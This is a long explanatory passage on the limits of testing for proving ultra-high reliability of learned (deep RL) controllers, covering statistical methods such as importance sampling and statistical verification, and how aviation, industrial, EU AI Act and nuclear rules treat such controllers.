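Engineers knew about this problem long before deep RL. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single unit would take more than a million years on average to fail, and 10,000 units running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

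Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to keep fixing faults and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing faults one by one had reduced a program's failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. They extended this trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults appear less and less often.

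Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Redundancy is the other way around the testing problem. Suppose three programs vote on every action, each fails on one input in a million, and they act once a second. If they fail independently, two of them fail together only about once in 100 million hours. But if they tend to fail on the same inputs, that could happen as often as about once in a hundred hours. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written programs processed a million inputs. The programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. There would be even less reason to expect independence from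 three networks that learned in the same simulator, since they would share its errors.

Testing can't show that failures are independent when they are very rare, either. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of continuous testing would probably not produce one.

Nobody can show by testing alone that a controller, whether learned or conventional, fails less than once in a billion hours. Comparing the two therefore depends on the other evidence available for each.

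### Confidence that comes before the test

Littlewood and Strigini treat this other evidence mathematically. They start with an engineer's belief about the failure rate before the test and update it with the result. For an engineer who begins with no information at all, the probability of another t hours without failure after a clean test of t₀ hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After four clean years, this engineer should expect an 80% chance of a fifth clean year and a 50% chance of four more. The engineer must observe a billion clean hours before expecting a 50% chance of another billion.

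An engineer who already has good reason to trust the controller needs less testing, but the calculation then depends mostly on that reason. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer can test the controller for only a thousand hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The engineer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

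A good record with similar products helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the engineer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes give only a 92% chance that the next controller will meet its requirement, and that assumes the next project resembles the previous ten.

The strongest argument for understanding the controller is that tests are weakest at very low failure rates. Engineers can have some confidence in a PID loop before any test because they know its formula and stability margin, but with a large network they have to rely more on tests. If they put a simple filter around the network, the network itself may need to be only moderately reliable.

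Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered their argument valid about 20 years later. They added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a researcher who had revisited the problem for self-driving cars similarly concluded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence in a car after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence in it.

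### What retraining does to the evidence

A retrained network may fail where the old version worked, and Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with repairs to ordinary software. A bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit, so engineers need high confidence that the repair introduced no new fault. The only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain that confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

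Judged separately, each daily version of BCOOLER's networks had at most 24 hours of evidence, which rules out only failure rates above one every eight hours. Judging them separately is too strict if successive versions behave almost identically, but someone has to show that they do.

Suppose each daily update independently has a probability q of introducing a dangerous fault. To keep the chance of any such fault in a year below 5%, q must be below about one in 7,000. Showing this from experience alone would take about 21,000 updates without a dangerous fault, or 58 years of daily retraining.

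An operator could instead test the whole procedure, including the daily data, the retraining and the checks before each release. Months of operation then count as evidence about the procedure, even though no single network ran for long. But assuming a constant failure rate is harder to defend, because the procedure keeps receiving new data and one bad batch could produce a bad network.

Freezing the policy and updating it only once a year avoids most of the problem, but the controller then adapts more slowly to wear. The evidence for an independent safety filter remains valid after the update, but the operator should still check whether the new policy puts the filter into situations that the old policy never did.

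### Testing dangerous events more often

Most hours of testing are uneventful. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated that self-driving cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

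Importance sampling reduces the waste by creating dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then correcting for the difference. Testers give each simulated run the weight

weight = (real probability of the scenario) / (probability of the scenario in the test)

and estimate the failure probability as

(sum of the weights of the failed runs) / (number of runs)

Suppose a drone meets a severe gust on one flight in 100,000 and crashes in 20% of these gusts. It then crashes on one flight in 500,000, so ordinary testing would need about half a million flights to see a single crash. If the testers put a gust in half of 1,000 simulated flights, they should see about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, which gives

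100 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000002

This gives the correct crash rate, one in 500,000, from only 1,000 runs. But if severe gusts are five times as common as the testers believe, the true crash rate is five times their estimate. The method also needs some chance of sampling every kind of failure. If the drone also crashes when a sensor freezes and the simulator has no frozen sensors, reweighting will not reveal those crashes.

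Choosing the dangerous situations is harder in traffic, where a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used deep RL to choose them, training the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car under test. The training started from data on how people normally drive. It was difficult because almost every moment of driving is safe and gives the network little information about crashes, so their method removes these moments and trains on the rest. In an example from Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the method keeps the moment when another driver runs a red light and drops the long periods when everybody behaves as expected.

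Feng and colleagues tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic. They report that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. At that rate, a test of 3 million hours would take 30 to 3,000 hours.

They also say that the acceleration does not bias the result. This is important, but it holds relative to their model of normal traffic. If the driving data contain no example of a mattress falling off a lorry, an unbiased estimate from those data won't include crashes caused by fallen mattresses. The method is therefore much better at measuring the risk from known kinds of dangerous driving than at finding new kinds.

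### Judging a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old controller to estimate how a new policy would perform, so nobody has to run the new policy. The basic method also reweights the data. For each step in a log, it calculates

(probability that the new policy takes the logged action) / (probability that the old controller takes it)

and multiplies these ratios over the whole run. Runs that resemble what the new policy would have done count for more.

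Long runs make this estimate unreliable. Suppose the old controller chose between two actions with equal probability, while the new policy chooses one of them 90% of the time. A 20-step run in which the old controller took the favoured action every time gets a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, but only about one run in a million is like this. The estimate can therefore depend almost entirely on a few such runs, or the data may contain none of them.

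Testing a new policy on the old controller's logs fails completely if the old controller would never have taken the new policy's action. This is common in plants, because a PID loop or a fixed rule always responds to the same readings in the same way. Engineers can use a model to predict what the new action would have done, but the estimate is then only as good as the model.

Rare failures are even harder to estimate from logs. If the logs contain no accidents, the estimated accident rate is zero however dangerous the new policy may be, because every weight multiplies a zero. Off-policy evaluation is more useful for comparing routine measures, such as energy use, when the old controller varied its actions and the new policy stays close to them.

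### Statistically verified operating regions

Statistical model checking applies the logic of the failure-free test to a simulator. An engineer defines a range of scenarios, draws some at random and checks each run for violations. If n runs produce none, the engineer can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the probability of a violation is at most ε, provided that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

With both ε and δ at 1%, this takes 459 runs. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method can handle policies far too large for a proof over all states. Unlike such a proof, it allows a small probability of failure.

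Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built this test into training. They worked on a pole balanced on a moving cart, with four state variables, and a quadrotor with 12. Their method has five steps:

1. Use a simple linear model to calculate a region of starting states from which a conventional controller should be safe.
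2. Train a neural network on a sample of starting states and disturbances from that region.
3. Test the network on new random scenarios.
4. If it breaks a limit or performs worse than promised, add the failed scenarios to the training set, retrain and start the test again from zero.
5. If it passes, enlarge the region in one direction and repeat. If no network passes for the larger region, go back to the last one that worked.

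The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the original one for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If both figures are volumes, as the method's objective suggests, each region widened by an average of about 57% per dimension, and the quadrotor's figure is larger because its region has more dimensions.

Curcio and colleagues trained their networks with an evolution strategy, which is close to the random search that Mania and colleagues used on the MuJoCo tasks and isn't deep RL in the usual sense. They also trained four versions of a popular deep RL algorithm, three of which had extra features intended to improve safety or build on a conventional controller. All four failed the test, with violations in 2.6% to 48% of runs in the original regions and 7% to 54% in the enlarged ones.

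This result leaves open whether deep RL can pass. The evolution strategy used about 14,000 processor-core hours on the quadrotor, while each deep RL policy used about ten. The evolution strategy also trained repeatedly on the scenarios it had failed. A fairer comparison would give deep RL the same computing time and the same failed scenarios. The result does show that a policy can still break its limits often after its learning curve has levelled off.

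On real hardware, Curcio and colleagues compared only their verified networks with the conventional controller. The networks generally tracked their targets more accurately, and on the quadrotor they kept working when wind from a large fan made the conventional controller fail.

The less successful networks show the certificate's limits more clearly. Every network, including those from the first stage of training, had to pass the statistical test before its region could grow. But neither first-stage quadrotor network could complete a flight course in a more detailed simulator, and one of the two first-stage cart networks failed to stabilise the pole. The flight course may have taken the quadrotor outside its small verified region. Even so, an operator who relied on the certificate alone would have installed networks that didn't work.

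The certificate still allows violations in up to one run in 100, and this bound holds only for scenarios drawn from the chosen distribution and for the length of a run. Reducing ε to one in a million at 95% confidence would take about 3 million runs.

Retraining and retesting until a network passes also raises the risk of accepting one that should have failed. If 50 successive networks each break a limit in 1% of runs, and each has about a 1% chance of passing by luck, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one passes. Engineers can guard against this by testing the final network once more on fresh scenarios.

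### Deploy, refuse or abstain

A plant owner has to decide whether to install a particular policy. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with three possible outcomes: deploy the policy, refuse it, or abstain and keep using a conventional controller.

The owner first writes a "deployment contract", which lists the conditions the policy must handle and how likely each is. In Jang and colleagues' tests, 70% of the scenarios were normal and 30% included stresses such as sensor noise, delay or drift. A policy failed a scenario if it had a poor combined score for limit violations, worst-case results and recovery time. Jang and colleagues counted a policy as unsafe if it failed more than 5% of the scenarios.

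For each policy, a search program looks for the stresses at which it begins to fail, concentrating on those that are likely under the contract. A separate neural network uses the results to predict how risky the policy is. Because this prediction can be too optimistic, Jang and colleagues compared such predictions with the results of fresh tests on 500 other policies. They used the errors to calculate a margin, which the rule adds to each new prediction:

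- deploy if predicted risk + margin is at most 5%;
- refuse if the predicted risk alone is above 5%;
- abstain in all other cases.

For example, with a margin of 2 percentage points, the rule would deploy a policy with a predicted risk of 1%, abstain at 4% and refuse at 9%.

Jang and colleagues prove that the probability of a policy being both deployed and unsafe is at most 10%, but the share of deployed policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the rule deploys half of all policies, up to one in five of those deployed could be unsafe. And if only 8% of the policies in the pool are unsafe, an owner could deploy the whole pool and still meet the bound.

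The measured results were better than the bound requires. In simulations of a paper mill and a standard chemical plant, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, and the rule was conclusive for 88.6% of policies. With the best alternative, 8.6% of the deployed policies were unsafe, and the test was conclusive for 79.8%. The rule is therefore a better way to choose between policies, but a policy that passes may still fail in one scenario out of 20, so an owner would need the fallback controller and other safeguards.

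The proof also holds only if the new policy comes from the same pool as the 500 used for calibration, as if drawn at random. Engineers often choose a policy in other ways, such as training many and installing the one that looks best. Jang and colleagues list this kind of selection as a violation of their assumption, along with training that changes over time, so a policy that keeps learning in service would soon fall outside the guarantee.

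### When the simulator is wrong

Both 2026 methods draw their scenarios from a simulator, and neither guarantee covers differences between that simulator and the real machine. Jang and colleagues call their guarantees "simulator-relative" and measured what happens when conditions in service differ from those in the contract. Unsafe deployments rose from 4.4% to 7.2% at a 10% shift and to 19.4% at a 30% shift. Regular recalibration on new data reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. These tests were also simulations, so they cover only the kinds of change the researchers thought to include.

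Faster computers don't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli noted that a slow system is easier to test because engineers can run its decisions much faster than real time. If each test took a tenth of a second, a cooling controller that acts every five minutes would need about 380 years of computing to produce one expected failure at the one-in-a-billion level in their formula. A thousand computers could do this in under five months. But failures in a cooling plant usually build up over many decisions, so tests of single decisions would miss some of them. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap simulation had made much longer tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct.

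A cautious operator can allow for such doubts by assuming that the controller fails whenever the simulator is wrong in a way that matters, as Littlewood and Strigini suggested for modelling assumptions in general. This gives

real failure rate ≤ failure rate where the simulator is right + rate at which the simulator is wrong

If an important condition missing from the simulator occurs once in 10,000 hours of real operation, the operator can't claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours, even after a billion simulated hours without a failure. This limit assumes that the policy fails whenever the condition occurs. That is pessimistic, since the policy may sometimes cope, but simulated runs can't show how often it will.

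Engineers can reduce the last term by studying the machine, as the waste-collecting boat's developers did when they measured its control unit and found the missing limit on thrust. If they only compare the simulator with the machine, the 3/r formula applies again. Showing that the simulator misses something important less than once in a million hours would take about 3 million hours of real operation, as long as the test the simulator was meant to replace.

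## What regulators and safety standards accept as evidence

Regulators approve airliners whose most critical systems must fail less than about once in a billion hours. No practical test can show that level of reliability, so regulators also examine how the engineers identified the dangers, wrote the requirements and built the software. Some engineers argue that a learned policy can pass under the same rules if the regulator assesses the whole machine, including its limits and backups. Others reply that the rules depend on a reviewer being able to trace code line by line to written requirements, which nobody can do with trained weights.

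### How conventional assurance works

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the machine could hurt somebody, estimate how often each would happen, and decide how often would be tolerable. If the estimate for a hazard is too far above the tolerable rate, they add a safety function, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a reactor gets too high.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems built from electronics and software, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act only in rare emergencies, each level limits the probability of failing when needed, and for those that work continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures.

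| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Suppose a reactor's control system lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and its owner can tolerate one burst vessel in 5,000 years. The highest acceptable probability that the valve fails when needed is

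(1 / 5,000) ÷ (1 / 10) = 0.002

or one in 500, which is SIL 2. Now suppose a learned policy saves energy by running the reactor closer to its limit, and needs the valve once a year. The valve may then fail only one time in 5,000, which is SIL 3 and usually costs much more to build and check. A learned policy can therefore make the safety system's job harder even when it has no safety function itself. An assessor would therefore want to know how often the policy triggers its safeguards.

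Under IEC 61508, engineers can't claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they develop it as a safety system. A learned policy used as an ordinary control system needs far weaker evidence than a safety function does, but showing that rate by failure-free testing alone would still take about 300,000 hours. Engineers can avoid that much testing by assuming that the policy fails more often and making the safety function more reliable.

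The numerical limits apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Software makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise, so the standard recommends software development methods for each level instead of setting a failure rate. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice doesn't ban learned control, but it gives engineers no method for assuring it.

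Aircraft software has its own guidance, DO-178C, with five levels that depend on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones until they can write code for it. For example:

1. The aircraft must not stall.
2. The flight-control system must keep the wing's angle to the airflow below 15 degrees.
3. The software must reduce the pilot's nose-up command when the measured angle passes 13 degrees.
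4. A few lines of code compare the measurement with 13 and reduce the command.

A reviewer can follow this chain down to check that engineers have implemented every requirement, and back up to check that every line of code has a purpose. Engineers must remove or justify any line without one, because it might do something nobody asked for. They write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. At the highest level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

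Engineers in many industries bring this evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that the machine is safe enough for a stated use. It splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on a test, an analysis or a proof. These narrower claims don't have to rest on code, which is why people who want to certify learned policies tend to favour safety cases.

### Where training breaks the chain

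In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration expects its existing regulations to be adequate for a neural network with fixed weights, because they require only that a system performs its intended function and that its failures don't create unacceptable hazards. But it considers the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate, because engineers can't derive a network's weights from requirements or trace the weights back to them.

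Measuring which code the tests ran also loses most of its value. Take the small network from the discussion of proofs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from 0 to 1

A programmer would write the ReLU function once and call it twice. A single test at x = 0.2 runs every line of it, since the first call receives a positive number and the second a negative one. If somebody mistakenly changed the 0.5 to 5, the test would still run every line and return the correct answer, 0.2, but at x = 0.8 the network would output 0.8 instead of 0.5. The network's behaviour depends on numbers like this one, and running every line of code does very little to check them.

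| Step | Ordinary software | Frozen learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers list the machine's hazards | They still can, but the policy may find new ways to cause them |
| Detailed requirements | Each follows from a broader one | The chain stops at the network |
| Tracing code to requirements | Possible for every line | Possible for the program that runs the network, but not for the weights |
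| Measuring test coverage | Exposes untested decisions | A few tests can run all the code |
| Failure analysis | Engineers work out the effect of each fault | They may be unable to list the network's possible mistakes |
| Testing the whole machine | Possible | Possible, but it can't show very low failure rates |

Unlike other machine learning, reinforcement learning has no fixed set of training examples for a reviewer to inspect. An engineer who trains a network to recognise runways can show a reviewer the labelled photographs and argue that they are representative. A control policy's own actions in a simulator determine what it experiences, and the reward determines what it learns from this. A reviewer would therefore need evidence about the simulator, the reward and the range of training conditions. Imrie and colleagues had to adapt the AMLAS method because it was written for networks trained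 on labelled examples.

The FAA has worked with NASA on an alternative to tracing, called the Overarching Properties. An applicant would argue that the intended behaviour is right (intent), that the system does what was intended (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Reviewers of ordinary software can look for code that serves no requirement, but a neural network has no separate part that they could identify as producing the extra behaviour.

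### Aviation guidance on learned and learning systems

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which engineers train before use and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can assure a frozen network once and repeat the work for each update. They can't check every version of a network that keeps learning, so they would have to assure the learning process itself, and the FAA thinks this may require new regulations. In 2024, the FAA expected the assurance of learning AI to remain a research topic for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for assuring frozen networks in highly critical roles might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

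Meanwhile, the agency wants companies to start with small drones and with functions whose failure would have minor effects. For each project, it agrees with the company on what evidence is needed. This is slow, but probably sensible while nobody yet knows which evidence is good enough.

The FAA's roadmap doesn't mention reinforcement learning. A policy trained that way and then frozen would still count as learned AI, because the definition depends only on whether the weights change in service. The FAA also plans research on run-time protection, and asks why a backup system that can guarantee safety isn't the primary one. The usual reason is that the primary system performs better, as it did on Real-DRL's robot.

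The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further on reinforcement learning, though only in draft guidance. It sorts AI into four levels:

- Level 0 processes information with no link to decisions;
- Level 1 assists a person;
- Level 2 acts under human oversight;
- Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention in real time.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data with or without labels), but leaves reinforcement learning for later. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to fly a drone without human supervision would therefore be outside the proposal because of both its training method and its level.

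EASA's newer guidance fills part of this gap. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. This is the clearest sign so far that an aviation regulator is preparing to assess such policies, but the paper is still a proposal, and concept papers are non-binding guidance.

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said regulators should ask applicants what the system is for and where its limits are, whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions, how the evidence connects to the safety assessment, and how the operator will notice worsening performance. EASA also warned that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, since the person needs training, workable alerts and a realistic way to take over. These are good questions to ask about a learned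 policy, but they don't establish how strong the answers must be.

The industry's own standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, began work in 2019. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that the committee found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft of the new standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, in August and September 2025. That August, SAE International (2025) was aiming to publish it in June 2026, while EUROCAE had listed the end of December 2026.

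| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Version I, July 2024 | Not named, but frozen policies fit its definition of learned AI |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | Left for later |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposal, June 2026 | Included |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in 2025, publication planned for 2026 | Not mentioned in the notice of consultation |

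EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft only as a standard for products "implementing AI". In its roadmap, the FAA says the committee's planned standard is for learned AI, which suggests it won't cover policies that keep learning in service.

### When a policy is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes extra requirements on high-risk AI systems. A controller is high-risk if certain EU safety laws, such as those on lifts and pressure equipment, require an outside body to assess a product, and the controller is either that product or a safety component of it. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

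A law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A lot depends on the term "safety component", which the Act defines to include any component whose failure endangers people or property. Its explanatory text on infrastructure is narrower, describing systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in computing centres.

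A learned policy that shuts off a water pump at high pressure would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that picks cheaper cooling setpoints probably wouldn't. A policy that decides how much power each generator produces is much harder to classify. Its failure could cause a blackout, which fits the definition. But the grid can't function without some system doing that job, so the explanatory text seems to exclude it. This is odd, because its failure could do more harm than the failure of many fire alarms.

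The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, explain the system's limits, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. If it keeps learning in service, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs distort later training. The Act doesn't rule out deep RL, because it sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require anybody to trace weights to requirements. Developers of infrastructure systems normally assess their own compliance, so the Act provides less independent scrutiny than aircraft certification, but it may produce much better records than plants keep today.

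The EU AI Act applies to aircraft through an amendment to the EU's main aviation law. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules.

### Industrial plants, grids and nuclear reactors

Operators of power stations and waterworks can get more direct advice from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published this voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

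The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also advise owners to make sure every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance what will trigger the change. They recommend testing new systems on separate equipment, including real hardware, before trying them in production. Google and ENEOS had already used many of these safeguards, so the guidance mostly confirms what careful operators already do.

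A person can approve a policy's actions at a slow plant, but on a machine as fast as the TCV tokamak, they can only set limits and decide whether to leave the policy on.

CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly address office and business computing. They say it is an open question whether tools that explain a neural network's decisions are good enough for industrial use. They mention reinforcement learning only as a type of machine learning and give no separate advice on it.

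Their advice to keep refining models with new plant data is harder to reconcile with assurance, because retraining can undermine earlier test evidence. The only check they recommend with it is validating models in simulation before deployment.

Grid regulators focus on how the grid performs. In North America, NERC writes mandatory reliability standards that put certified human operators in charge of the transmission system in real time. Operators must keep the grid able to survive the loss of a major line or generator. The standards include no procedure for approving a control algorithm, so an operator that used a learned policy would remain responsible for the result.

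Nuclear rules are stricter about what a controller can affect. US design criteria require the reactor's shutdown system to be separate from its ordinary control systems, so that a control failure leaves the protection intact. In principle, this leaves more room for a learned policy in ordinary control than in reactor protection. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper builds on existing safety engineering but doesn't include a procedure for approving a learned controller.

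### Standards that start from the whole system

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed the gap in IEC 61508 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), *Functional safety and AI systems*. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure the first with existing safety standards, and the second by adding other methods that they can identify. No known set of methods is enough to assure the third. A large deep RL policy would probably belong in the second class at best. There is a stronger case for putting a small network in the first class if engineers can verify it completely.

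The report also distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that could affect one only indirectly, and AI that designers have isolated from it. The learned policy on the reactor would be in the second group, because it makes the valve operate more often. Technical reports contain no requirements, but the committee has been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that would contain them.

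UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a safety case, in which the developer argues that the product is safe without human supervision. The safety case must address a long list of topics, including machine learning, and an independent assessor must check it. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular test or a maximum accident rate, so it can be applied to systems with trained weights. But the result depends heavily on the assessor's judgment, since a well-written argument can make weak evidence look convincing.

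The developer must also choose measurements that show whether the safety case still holds in service. Suppose the safety case for a delivery robot is based on its safety filter having to correct the learned policy at most once a month. If the filter makes five corrections in a week, something in the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. This requirement is useful for learned policies because the measurements can reveal a changed environment or a bad update before an accident happens.

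### Approved controllers

A search of public sources up to October 2026 found no deep RL controller that a regulator or certification body had approved for a safety function.

The closest case is ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems to which ACAS Xu belongs. The FAA says the ACAS X standards replaced logic designed scenario by scenario with risk models developed through machine learning. The system's advice, like ACAS Xu's original table, comes from solving Markov decision processes, so it shares the mathematics of reinforcement learning. But reviewers assessed a fixed table rather than a neural network.

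Air traffic control offers a more recent example, still at the research stage. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages Britain's en route air traffic, built a simulation of London's airspace using data from over 20 million flights and trained a deep RL agent in it to manage aircraft. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* uses the agent as a case study to argue that such a system is explainable, but a case study doesn't amount to approval.

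The lack of approvals is only weak evidence that a deep RL controller would fail an assessment. Certificates for industrial equipment are often private, and designers have had little reason to seek approval for a learned policy when something else could perform the safety function. The X-62A had safety trips and pilots, and the ENEOS column had interlocks. Engineers could assess the trips and interlocks with established methods.
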